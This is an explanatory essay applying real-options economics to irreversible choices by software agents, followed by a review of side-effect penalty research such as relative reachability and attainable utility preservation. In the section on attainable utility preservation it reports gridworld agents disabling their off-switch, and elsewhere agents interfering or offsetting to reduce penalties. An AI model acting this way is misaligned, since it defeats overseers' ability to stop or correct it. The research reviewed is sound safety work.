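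Pindyck's main derivation needs a traded asset, or combination of assets, whose price moves exactly with V, so that the market determines the right allowance for risk. No such asset exists for a colleague's folder. The formula still works without one, but someone has to choose the discount rate, and Pindyck says that no theory gives the correct rate without restrictive assumptions about people's preferences. Borison (2003), in *Real Options Analysis*, complains that writers on real options often leave such assumptions unstated, and that the assumptions behind different methods contradict each other. The "half of S" rule is therefore best read as an illustration of how large the margin can be, and should not be built into an agent as a constant.

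### Why only bad news matters

Volatility always favours waiting, even though it makes good outcomes better as well as bad ones worse. Bernanke (1980) explained why in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, using a model that does not depend on random drift. An investor can commit to a project in any period up to a deadline. The project costs more the longer she waits, but each period brings news about what it will earn. She should commit now only if the cost of waiting one period exceeds the chance that the next period's news will make her regret committing, multiplied by the average size of that regret.

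This rule leaves out good news because an investor who waits and hears good news can still invest, and has lost only the cost of delay. Waiting helps her only when the news is bad enough to change her mind. Economists call this the bad news principle. Bernanke used it to explain why business investment can collapse suddenly. In his example, energy exporters form a cartel that may not last. Firms in an importing country don't know whether to buy machines that save energy or ones that use a lot of it, so they may buy neither for a while, even though either looks better than leaving the money idle.

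For deletion, bad news means learning that someone needed the files, and only outcomes in which the agent would regret the deletion affect the decision to wait. For the folder, the agent weighs $5 of delay against $61 of expected regret, so asking first has an advantage of $56. If a junk folder would also be slowing the server, so that removing it today or tomorrow would save another $1,000, deleting today would be worth $820 instead of $20, and asking first would be worth $876 instead of $76. The advantage of asking would still be $56. If the colleague's possible loss rose from $400 to $500 instead, the advantage would grow to $76.

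Bernanke observes that a project with an arbitrarily large expected value can be worth postponing, while one with a small positive value should go ahead at once. The agent should therefore consider how much of the benefit would be lost by waiting overnight, even when the total benefit is large. Uncertainty that will not clear up soon gives no reason to wait, however bad the worst outcome. It may still be a reason never to delete, because the ordinary cost-benefit test counts the possible loss in full.

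### When the act can be partly undone

The cases so far have assumed a total loss. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) models a firm that can sell its equipment later, perhaps for less than it paid, and buy more later, perhaps at a higher price. The paper uses two terms from finance: a call option is the right to buy something at a set price, and a put option is the right to sell at one. A firm that buys a machine today gives up the call option to buy it later but acquires a put option to resell it.

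Consider a manager who values one more machine as if the firm could never buy or sell again. Abel and colleagues show that, for the last machine worth buying, this simple estimate should equal

price of the machine + value of the call option given up − value of the put option gained,

with both options discounted to the present. Dividing by the price gives what they call the option value multiple, which plays the same part as β/(β − 1). If the firm cannot resell the machine, there is no put option and the multiple is above one, as in McDonald and Siegel's model. A better resale price makes the put option more valuable and lowers the multiple. If the firm can resell the machine but will have no later chance to buy one, the multiple falls below one, and the firm should buy a machine that looks slightly unprofitable.

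Irreversibility alone therefore does not justify a margin. When a firm can neither resell the machine nor buy one later, both options are worthless and the ordinary test is correct. Likewise, an agent that cannot postpone a deletion needs no margin for the value of waiting, even if nobody can undo the deletion.

Being able to restore deleted files for a price works like a put option. If the colleague could have the folder rebuilt for $50, the option to restore it would be worth 0.2 × ($400 − $50), or $70. That is more than the $56 advantage of asking first, so the agent should delete today. In the model with random drift, the agent could likewise delete files worth more than half of S if they could be restored for a price.

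Restoration also changes which news matters. Once the folder can be rebuilt for $50, whether the colleague values it at $400 or $4,000 doesn't affect the decision, because the loss is $50 either way. Abel and colleagues found the same for firms. A firm sells after very bad news and buys more after very good news, so making either kind more extreme doesn't change today's choice. They call this the "Goldilocks principle", since only news between the two extremes counts. More uncertainty also no longer clearly favours waiting, because it raises the value of the put option as well as the call option. All of this depends on the restoration working. If the rebuilt folder lacked something the colleague needed, the most extreme losses would matter again.

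### How real option value relates to quasi-option value

The investment and environmental traditions measure the value of waiting from different baselines. Real option value is the best the decision-maker can do if she can wait and learn, minus the best she can do if she must choose now or never. In Traeger's notation, it is max{Vˡ(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{Vⁿ(1), Vⁿ(0)}. For the folder, that is $76 − $20 = $56. QOV is higher, at $61, because it subtracts the $15 value of postponing without learning instead of the $20.

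Traeger's third proposition connects the two:

Real option value = QOV + SOV − [NPV]₊ − [Vˡ(0) − Vˡ(1)]₋

Here [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and [x]₋ is x if x is negative and zero otherwise. For the folder, the formula gives $61 + $15 − $20 − $0 = $56. The last term matters only when acting today is better than waiting. It keeps real option value from falling below zero, since nobody has to use an option. If delay costs $90, the formula gives $8 + $0 − $20 + $12 = $0.

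| Folder case | NPV | SOV | QOV | Real option value | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | $20 | $15 | $61 | $56 | Ask first |
| Delay costs $90 | $20 | $0 | $8 | $0 | Delete today |
| 30% chance she needs it | −$20 | $0 | $66.50 | $66.50 | Ask first |

Fisher claimed that the two values were always the same. He wanted to give environmental economists a "license" to use the much larger body of results on investment and financial options. In his proof, he writes both quantities in real option value as a choice between developing now and postponing, then cancels the terms they share. This works only if postponing is the better choice in both. The folder case fails this condition, because an agent that expects to learn nothing does better by deleting today for $20 than tomorrow for $15. As a result, Fisher's final formula gives $61, but the difference he set out to calculate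 is $56.

Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the error. They split real option value into QOV and a "postponement value", which is what a person gains or loses by delaying when she learns nothing. For the folder, the postponement value is −$5, the cost of delay. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, argued that each side had overlooked the other's case. The two values can be equal when the decision-maker would not act today even without the prospect of learning, as in the last row of the table, but only if SOV is also zero there, because real option value includes any gain from acting later without new information.

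The dispute ended largely in Mensink and Requate's favour. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded in a 2005 reply that real option value and QOV are equal only in special cases. The 2015 paper gives a larger example, a factory that costs 1,600 to build. Building at once has an expected net value of 600, committing now to build next year is worth 545, and waiting to see next year's price before deciding is worth 773. Real option value is 173 and QOV is 227.

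The paper recommends real option value for practical work because QOV alone cannot settle a decision. That is right if the only question is whether to wait, because a positive real option value means waiting is better. Traeger agrees that real option value is the simpler rule, but thinks QOV and SOV are more useful for explaining a decision, since they separate what is gained by learning from what is lost by delay. An agent's designer may need that separation, because improving the colleague's answer and shortening the wait are different tasks.

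Calculating QOV also requires a date by which the decision-maker will have learned something and must choose, and the model with random drift has no such date. Real option value is still easy to calculate in that model. For the files worth $80, it is $11.25, which is the $31.25 value of the right to delete minus the $20 gained by deleting today.

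## When uncertainty is a reason to act sooner

In the folder case, uncertainty about the colleague's needs was a reason to wait. That advice reflects a general claim called the irreversibility effect. If two people face the same irreversible choice with the same beliefs, the one who expects to learn more should leave more options open. This is a theorem that assumes certain conditions. When those conditions fail, the same uncertainty may make no difference, or may be a reason to delete, spend or install something today.

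Let x̂ be the first choice that leaves the most freedom later, x\* the best first choice for someone who expects good information, and x\*\* the best for someone who expects worse information. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, say the irreversibility effect holds if |x\* − x̂| ≤ |x\*\* − x̂|. For an agent that may delete any part of an archive, x̂ means deleting nothing.

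### The conditions

The effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to delete the folder, if information arrives by itself.

For choices of degree, the standard condition comes from Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. A decision-maker picks x₁, receives a signal, revises her beliefs and then picks x₂. Write ξ for her revised beliefs, a list of probabilities, and J(x₁, ξ) for the most she can then expect to gain. A better signal leaves her average belief unchanged but spreads out the beliefs she may end up with. What matters is therefore how the slope of J, the value of a little more x₁, varies with ξ:

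- If the slope is convex in ξ, spreading out beliefs raises its average, so better information raises x₁ or leaves it alone.
- If the slope is concave in ξ, better information lowers x₁ or leaves it alone.
- If it is neither, the answer depends on which signals the decision-maker compares.

Epstein applies this to a planner who can pave farmland now or later but can never restore it. An extra acre left intact is worth nothing if she later decides to pave it anyway, and otherwise is worth whatever she expects to gain by keeping it. Its value is convex because it stays at zero and then rises with the expected gain, so a planner who expects to learn more paves less now. The same reasoning applies to an agent that deletes part of an archive today and may delete more tomorrow, as long as today's deletions affect tomorrow only by limiting what is left.

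The result can fail when today's act also changes tomorrow's payoffs. In Epstein's example, a person divides her wealth among consumption in three periods and will learn something about the return on her later savings. She cannot save what she has already consumed, so saving is the flexible choice. The prospect of information gives her a reason to save more, because she will be able to invest better, but also a reason to save less, because better investment lets her worry less about the future. If her relative risk aversion is a constant α, she saves more when α is below 1 and less when α is above 1.

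Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar threshold for a good whose consumption may later prove harmful. The prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if prudence (−u‴/u″) is more than twice absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′), where u is the utility of consumption. With Epstein's utility function, this again requires α to be below 1.

A software agent can face the same conflict over a budget. Suppose it has $60 of credits that expire tomorrow night, and each dollar it spends today brings the user $1.50. Tomorrow it must attempt a job worth $200, using one or both of two tools that cost $30 each. Exactly one tool will work, each is equally likely to be the one that does, and there is no time to try one after the other.

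| Credits reserved for tomorrow | Value if the agent will learn which tool works | Value if it will not |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $90 | $90 |
| $30 | $245 | $145 |
| $60 | $200 | $200 |

An agent that expects to learn should spend $30 today, while one that does not should spend nothing, so the prospect of learning makes an irreversible expense worthwhile. Information is worth $100 to an agent that has reserved $30 but nothing to one that has reserved $60, because the second can run both tools. The irreversibility effect, by contrast, requires information to become more valuable as the decision-maker keeps more options open.

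Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1984 that, when each period's benefits are separate, the effect holds if total value has a single peak as the first choice varies. The budget case has several peaks. Without learning, reserving $20 is worse than reserving nothing, but reserving $30 is better than either. Freixas and Laffont also argued from a numerical example that a single peak was necessary. Narain and colleagues changed one payoff function in that example and restored the effect but not the single peak, so the condition is not necessary.

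They consider real violations unusual, because economists normally assume smoothly diminishing returns. In simulations of the savings problem, they found that the effect failed only when people were unwilling to shift consumption between periods, whatever their attitude to risk. This is less reassuring for software agents, which often deal with fixed fees and jobs that are useless unless finished.

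It can also be unclear which choice is more flexible. Epstein describes a firm that must buy machinery before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. Better information may lead the firm to buy more or less machinery, depending on how easily workers can replace machines. Narain and colleagues reply that the most flexible amount of machinery also changes, if flexibility means the range of output the firm can still produce. The effect still holds under that definition, but leaving more money unspent is no longer a reliable sign of caution.

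### When waiting is also irreversible

Waiting can also close off options. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) describes a polluted lake where another species replaces the trout. Cleaning the water later may not bring the trout back, whereas a government that controls pollution now can always allow it again. The paper therefore compares the value of future information after acting with its value after not acting. If the information is more valuable after acting, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting now.

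Climate policy involves irreversible losses whether we act or wait. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, contrasts emitting less today in case the damage is permanent with investing less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be a waste. According to Pindyck's (1998) summary of Kolstad's results in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, faster learning lowers today's emissions if policy involves no sunk cost, but could raise or lower them if some of the cost is sunk.

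In Pindyck's first model, uncertainty is a reason to wait. The harm done by each unit of pollution changes randomly over time, and society can end emissions by paying a one-time sunk cost. Paying is worthwhile only once the harm reaches a multiple of the ordinary cost-benefit threshold. This multiple is the same as in the investment model, two in the base case. Pollution that builds up in the meantime is a cost of delay, but it does not change the later decision because total harm is proportional to the stock of pollution.

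Ulph and Ulph (1997) report in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions. In a working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most parameter values, the prospect of better information about damage should reduce today's emission cuts. The prospect of learning more is therefore not automatically an argument for cutting more now, though the expected damage may justify large cuts by itself.

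A leaked credential is a comparable case for an agent. Suppose the agent finds a working database key on a public website late at night. If it revokes the key immediately, there is a 50% chance that it will interrupt a colleague's job and destroy $300 of work. Any such job will have finished by morning, so the agent could revoke the key then at no cost. But if it waits, there is a 10% chance that someone will use the key overnight to copy customer records, causing a $5,000 loss.

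Revoking now has an expected cost of $150, compared with $500 for waiting, so the agent should revoke now. Waiting would be better only if the chance of theft were below 3%. An agent following a rule against irreversible actions would wrongly wait, because the rule accounts for the lost job but not the copied records.

### When only acting brings the answer

In the cases so far, the agent could get information without taking the irreversible action. *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) calls this independent learning and contrasts it with dependent learning, in which development itself produces the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field off the California coast is worth developing. If drilling is the only way to find out, the case for some development becomes stronger. Fisher and Hanemann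 add that learning about environmental damage seldom depends on development.

A security patch that overwrites a server's saved state can be a case of dependent learning. Suppose an agent manages ten similar servers. The patch will either work on every server, for a net gain of $100 each, or corrupt the state on every server, for a net loss of $400 each. The chance of corruption is 30%, and the agent can find out which will happen only by installing the patch. The expected result per server is 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $400, or −$50, so the patch fails the ordinary expected-value test.

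The agent can try the patch on one server first. The trial loses $50 on average, but 70% of the time it shows that installing the patch on the other nine servers will gain $900 in total. If the agent continues only when the trial shows this gain, the plan is worth 0.7 × $900 − $50, or $580. If the patch were certain to lose $50 per server, the agent should never install it, so the trial is worthwhile only because the outcome is uncertain.

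The size of the necessary trial matters, as Fisher and Hanemann point out about development. If the fault showed up only after six installations, the trial would lose $300 on average and patching the remaining four servers would gain only $280, so the agent should not install the patch.

When several experiments would be equally informative, the agent should prefer one it can reverse. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (van Wijnbergen and Willems, 2012) applies this idea to a policymaker who does not know whether emissions cause global warming. In its model, warming in each period is noise plus either βc, where c is emissions, or a natural trend α. If c equals α/β, both theories predict the same warming, so years of observation at that level cannot show which is right. Either raising or cutting emissions would make the predictions differ. Since nobody can take extra emissions back, the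 policymaker should experiment by cutting them.

They cite acid rain as a precedent. Governments cut sulphur emissions while people still disputed the cause of acidity in Norwegian lakes, and the later fall in acidity largely settled the question.

### When the option will not last

A deadline can make it better to act now than to wait, even when a useful answer is on its way. In the unlabelled folder example, asking first is worth $76 and deleting today is worth $20. If the disk will fill tonight unless the agent frees some space, waiting for an answer would stop a shared database and lose $500 of orders. Asking first is then worth −$424, so the agent should delete the folder. If the disk only might fill, asking remains better as long as the chance is below 11.2%, which is the $56 advantage of asking divided by the $500 loss.

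But the agent may have another way to meet the deadline, which applies to the disk space and not to this particular folder. If it can clear a temporary cache that costs $10 to rebuild, it can do that tonight and ask about the folder tomorrow, for a total of $66.

A rival can also remove the option. Suppose an agent can buy the last nonrefundable seat on a train for $100. The user has a 60% chance of needing the seat, in which case it is worth $200 to her. She will know tomorrow whether she needs it. After the fare, buying now is worth $20 on average, and waiting is worth $60 on average if the seat is still there. The agent should buy now if the chance that someone else takes the seat is above two thirds.

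When rivals race to invest first, they can all lose the value of waiting. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg, 2024) models two firms that can add capacity at any time. With the simplest strategies, each firm invests early to get ahead of the other, until further investment has a net present value of zero. Firms that respond to each other's current capacity can keep some of the value of waiting, because each knows that investing more would lead the other to do the same. Two agents that buy for the same company have no reason to race if they can coordinate.

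### When waiting teaches nothing useful

Some information arrives in time but cannot change the decision. Suppose the colleague has left the company, and the only new evidence about the folder will be tomorrow's access log. The log will move the chance that someone needs the folder from 20% to either 17% or 23%. Deleting tomorrow would be worth $27 or $3, so the agent would delete in both cases. It would keep the folder only if the chance rose above 23.75% ($95/$400). The log cannot raise it that far, so waiting would only cost $5.

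Epstein's highway model gives the same result. Blurring two signals together affects the first decision only if one signal would have left the planner wanting to pave more and the other would not have.

### Maturing Markov decision processes

*When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models learning and deadlines together. In the paper, a Markov decision process (the standard reinforcement-learning model of states, actions and rewards) is "maturing" if it runs through stages, and each new stage brings more information but permanently removes some actions. An action available at one stage is "persistent" if it will still be available at the next and "expiring" if it won't.

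The model compares three ways to use the persistent actions:

- J_now is the value of carrying out the best one now.
- J_delay is the value of choosing one now but carrying it out at the next stage.
- J_adapt is the value of waiting for the next stage's information and then choosing.

The information gain is δ = J_adapt − J_delay. The delay cost, c, is an upper limit on what the agent can lose by postponing any one persistent action. J_adapt − J_now is therefore at least δ − c. If c is no greater than δ, the agent can leave the persistent actions for later and choose only among the expiring ones, which include ending the stage. Liu and colleagues call this the Expiring-Actions-First Principle. The principle does not mean that the agent should carry out every expiring action.

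For the folder, the QOV (δ) is $61 and the cost of delay (c) is $5, so the agent can leave the folder until tomorrow.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a day's delay costs $50, δ is $40 and c is $50, so the condition fails. Yet asking first is still worth $40, compared with $20 for deleting today. A second theorem covers such cases by comparing each persistent action with the best expiring one.

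Liu and colleagues tested the principle on a simulated shop that orders stock every Monday and Thursday. A cheap supplier takes orders only on Monday, before an updated forecast arrives. A more expensive supplier takes orders on either day and charges the same on both. All goods arrive the following Monday, so postponing an order from the expensive supplier until Thursday costs nothing. They trained the same learning algorithm twice, once with every order available and once without the option to use the expensive supplier on Monday. The restricted version earned 132.5 more on average in the simulation's monetary units, with a 95% confidence interval of 56.6 to 213.0.

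They then added a surcharge for expensive orders placed late. When it exceeded about 0.54 per unit, the best policy sometimes required ordering early. At a surcharge of 1, always deferring lowered the exact value by 2.6 on average, but the algorithm trained under that rule did better than one with every order available. This advantage disappeared at higher surcharges. A version that kept early orders unless the model's bounds ruled them out did better than the always-defer rule at every tested surcharge of 1 or more.

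Part of the benefit therefore comes from giving an imperfect learner fewer actions to consider. A second experiment, on transfers between five cash accounts, supports this. Restricting early transfers improved even a policy that chose at random, but a planner based on mathematical optimisation made the same transfers with or without the restriction. The results are better evidence that the rule helps agents learn than that waiting itself was worth these amounts.

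### A test for agents

Before an agent treats uncertainty as a reason to wait, it should be able to answer three questions:

- What will it learn, by when, and which possible answer would change its decision?
- What will anyone lose in the meantime, and will the action still be possible afterwards?
- Can it do something else now that would buy time or reveal the answer at a lower cost, such as clearing a cache or patching one server?

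The agent should then compare acting now with the best plan that includes waiting or a trial. Rough numbers are often enough. With the leaked key, the agent only needs to judge whether the chance of theft is above or below 3%. If it can't name a fact that would change its decision, uncertainty is not a reason to wait.

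## How side-effect penalties measure lost possibilities

An agent can weigh a deletion against a colleague's possible loss only if someone can estimate that loss. Designers often can't, so AI safety researchers turned to penalizing change in general.

Amodei and colleagues gave reasons to think penalizing side effects could work. People already like their surroundings reasonably well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Side effects also vary less from job to job than the jobs themselves do. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

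Krakovna and colleagues write the charge in a form that most later proposals share:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has produced, s′ is the baseline, d is the deviation measure, and the scaling factor β sets how much deviation matters compared with the task.

With a suitable β, the agent will spare a vase in its path but still break eggs for an omelette. Suppose it loses 1 point by going round the vase, earns 50 for the omelette, and is penalised 10 for breaking either the vase or the eggs. The agent takes the detour and makes the omelette, though nobody has told it anything about vases or eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but rule out the omelette. However, the agent spares the vase only because the detour loses fewer points than the penalty. If the detour lost 20 points, the agent would break the vase.

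### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. This works if only the agent changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues show how it can fail in Sushi, a gridworld (a simulated room divided into squares that the agent crosses one at a time). A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference. On a shared server, the same baseline could lead an agent to keep restoring drafts that a colleague has deliberately deleted.

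The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by stopping him. But this baseline creates a different problem called offsetting, in which the agent reverses what it was rewarded for doing. In the Vase gridworld, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore does best by removing the vase for the reward and then putting it back on the belt. An agent that rescued a folder from a disk due for wiping could likewise have a reason to delete the rescued copy.

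Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for removing the vase, when it does so. After that, the safe vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Comparing states one step apart misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. An inaction rollout fixes this by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing more. One rollout starts from the state after the action and another from the baseline, and the vase breaks only in the first. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two rollouts at every later step, giving less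 weight to more distant ones. If an agent schedules a clean-up script for midnight, no files have changed yet, so only a rollout that continues past midnight would include the loss.

### Three deviation measures

The measures start from reachability, which says how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If γ is 0.9 and y is five steps away, R is 0.59. If the agent can never get to y, R is 0. Krakovna and colleagues compare three ways of turning the difference between the present state and the baseline into a number:

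- Unreachability is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline.
- Relative reachability is the average of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0) over every state x. It measures how much harder each state has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline.
- Attainable utility is the average of |V(s′) − V(s)| over a set of goals, where V is the most reward the agent could still obtain under a given goal.

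Unreachability takes its maximum value of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity. It matters most when the task requires an irreversible step. Once an agent has permanently deleted the one file its user named, it could delete the rest of the disk without increasing the penalty.

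A room with 100 vases shows how the measures differ. Suppose a state records only which vases are intact, γ is 1, and attainable utility uses one goal per vase, worth 1 point if that vase is intact.

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |

In this room, the relative reachability penalty rises with each broken vase but soon levels off. The first breakage rules out half of all possible combinations of intact and broken vases, and each further breakage rules out half of those that remain. Breaking the tenth vase therefore adds less than 0.001 to the penalty. The increases shrink because the average counts every combination equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them, perhaps using human feedback.

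Attainable utility is proportional to the number of intact vases in this example only because of the goals chosen. If every goal required all 100 vases to be intact, breaking the first would lower attainable utility by the full 1 point, and breaking the other 99 would not lower it further.

### Results by baseline and measure

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination in Sushi, Vase and a third gridworld called Box. In Box, a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or push it to the right, which takes slightly longer. Even the push to the right is irreversible in a narrow sense, because the agent can move the box back but will then be on a different side of it from where it started.

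A simple learning agent trained for 10,000 episodes in each of 20 runs, and its behaviour was scored from 0 (undesired) to 1 (ideal). With no penalty, it scored 0.8 in Sushi, 0.98 in Vase and 0 in Box, so only Box tests whether a penalty prevents harm the agent would otherwise do. Sushi and Vase mainly test whether the penalty causes new harm.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box |
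|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Fails if discounted | Fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Pass | Fails in three of four versions | Pass |
| Inaction | Attainable utility | Pass | Fails or is unreliable | Pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Pass | Pass | Fail |
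| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Some passes are weak evidence that a penalty works. Unreachability measured against the starting state passes Sushi only because the agent can't restore that state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and has no influence. The only version of relative reachability that passes Vase with the inaction baseline uses no discounting and counts only losses. That version doesn't penalize moving the vase off the belt, because the move is reversible, so the agent has no penalty to offset.

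The test setup also favored the penalties. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever gave the best true score, which counted the safety that the agent's own reward left out. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The results show that some value of β works for the successful combinations, but not that designers could find it without already knowing which outcomes are harmful.

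### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli developed the attainable-utility measure into a method called attainable utility preservation. They assume that designers will get the reward wrong at first and correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already broken the factory's equipment, so the agent should keep its ability to pursue other goals. It receives

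R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could obtain under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the scaling factor. Dividing by the total expresses the change as a share of what the agent could otherwise achieve.

The auxiliary goals do not have to include the correct goal. The experiments used goals made by assigning random numbers to states. The method depends on different goals having many requirements in common. If an agent breaks a machine, for example, any goal that the machine would help with becomes harder to achieve. But the Q-values measure only what the agent could achieve, so the penalty may miss the loss of a folder that only a colleague can use.

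The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise the agent could disable its off-switch without penalty. An agent that has been switched off can achieve almost nothing, so disabling the switch increases what it can attain under nearly every goal.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, using 30 random goals. An agent with no penalty pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The full method, with the stepwise baseline and rollouts, avoided all three and did not interfere or offset. With the starting-state baseline, the agent interfered. With the inaction baseline, it offset its own effect by rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled the off-switch. The original relative reachability method failed the off-switch and offsetting tests, but Turner and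 colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized gains. Five random goals were enough to pass the crate test.

These gridworlds had only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. A SafeLife level has billions of states, and an agent can disturb living patterns just by walking near them. The paper concluded that penalties of this kind needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) worked on this problem in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

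They replaced the random goals with a single learned one. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it had seen into one number, which became the auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how high it could raise that number from different states, then usually trained on the task for 3.9 million steps with a gradually rising penalty. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent. The table compares the result with a standard learning algorithm without a penalty.

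| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

An agent with a cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. In the task with randomly appearing cells, it usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation therefore has its clearest advantage in environments that change on their own.

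The figures come from levels the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when the agents had more levels to learn. Adding auxiliary goals had improved results in the small gridworlds, but here four or eight goals worked no better than one, and the researchers could not explain why. Raising the final value of the scaling factor from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

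### Rewards for future tasks

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline misses some delayed harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for it when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent can't reduce its penalty by closing the door.

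"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" returns to comparing the agent's behavior with inaction from the beginning. It derives the penalty from the assumption that the agent may later have to do another task in the same place. In the first version, the agent earns an extra reward for every state it could still reach as a future goal, with all states equally likely to be chosen. A goal N steps away is worth γ^N, where γ is the discount factor.

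This version still encourages interference, since saving the sushi keeps more future goals possible. The revised version adds an imaginary second agent that did nothing during the first task. Both agents head for the future goal, and the real one gets the reward only when both have arrived, so the goal is worth γ^max(N, N′), where N′ is the second agent's number of steps. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent can never reach a goal that needs it, so the real agent has no reason to save it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when nothing in the environment is random. In that case, the reward also creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

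The table shows the average number of incidents per episode. Here the vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. In the last two columns, the agent must collect coins without trapping boxes.

| Extra reward | Sushi: interference | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
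| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can never return to the starting state. A reward for being able to return therefore had no effect in the coin tasks. The exact future-task method ran out of memory with three boxes. The neural network could handle three boxes, but the agent using it still trapped about one box per episode.

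### Why the way back matters

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, November 2026) shows what can go wrong when distance is the same in both directions. In its example, an agent can reach its goal in 10 time steps by crossing ice or in 20 by going around. If it crosses, it has a 50% chance of falling through and being stuck for the rest of the 50-step episode. Crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better.

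A planner with a symmetric distance will get this wrong. Falling takes one step, so if z is the agent's position before the fall, z′ its position afterwards and g the goal, the distance from z to z′ is at most 1. Symmetry makes the distance back from z′ to z at most 1 as well. The triangle inequality, which says that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route, then gives

d(z′, g) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, g) ≤ 1 + d(z, g).

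The planner therefore treats the fall as a delay of one step at most, when in fact the agent will never arrive.

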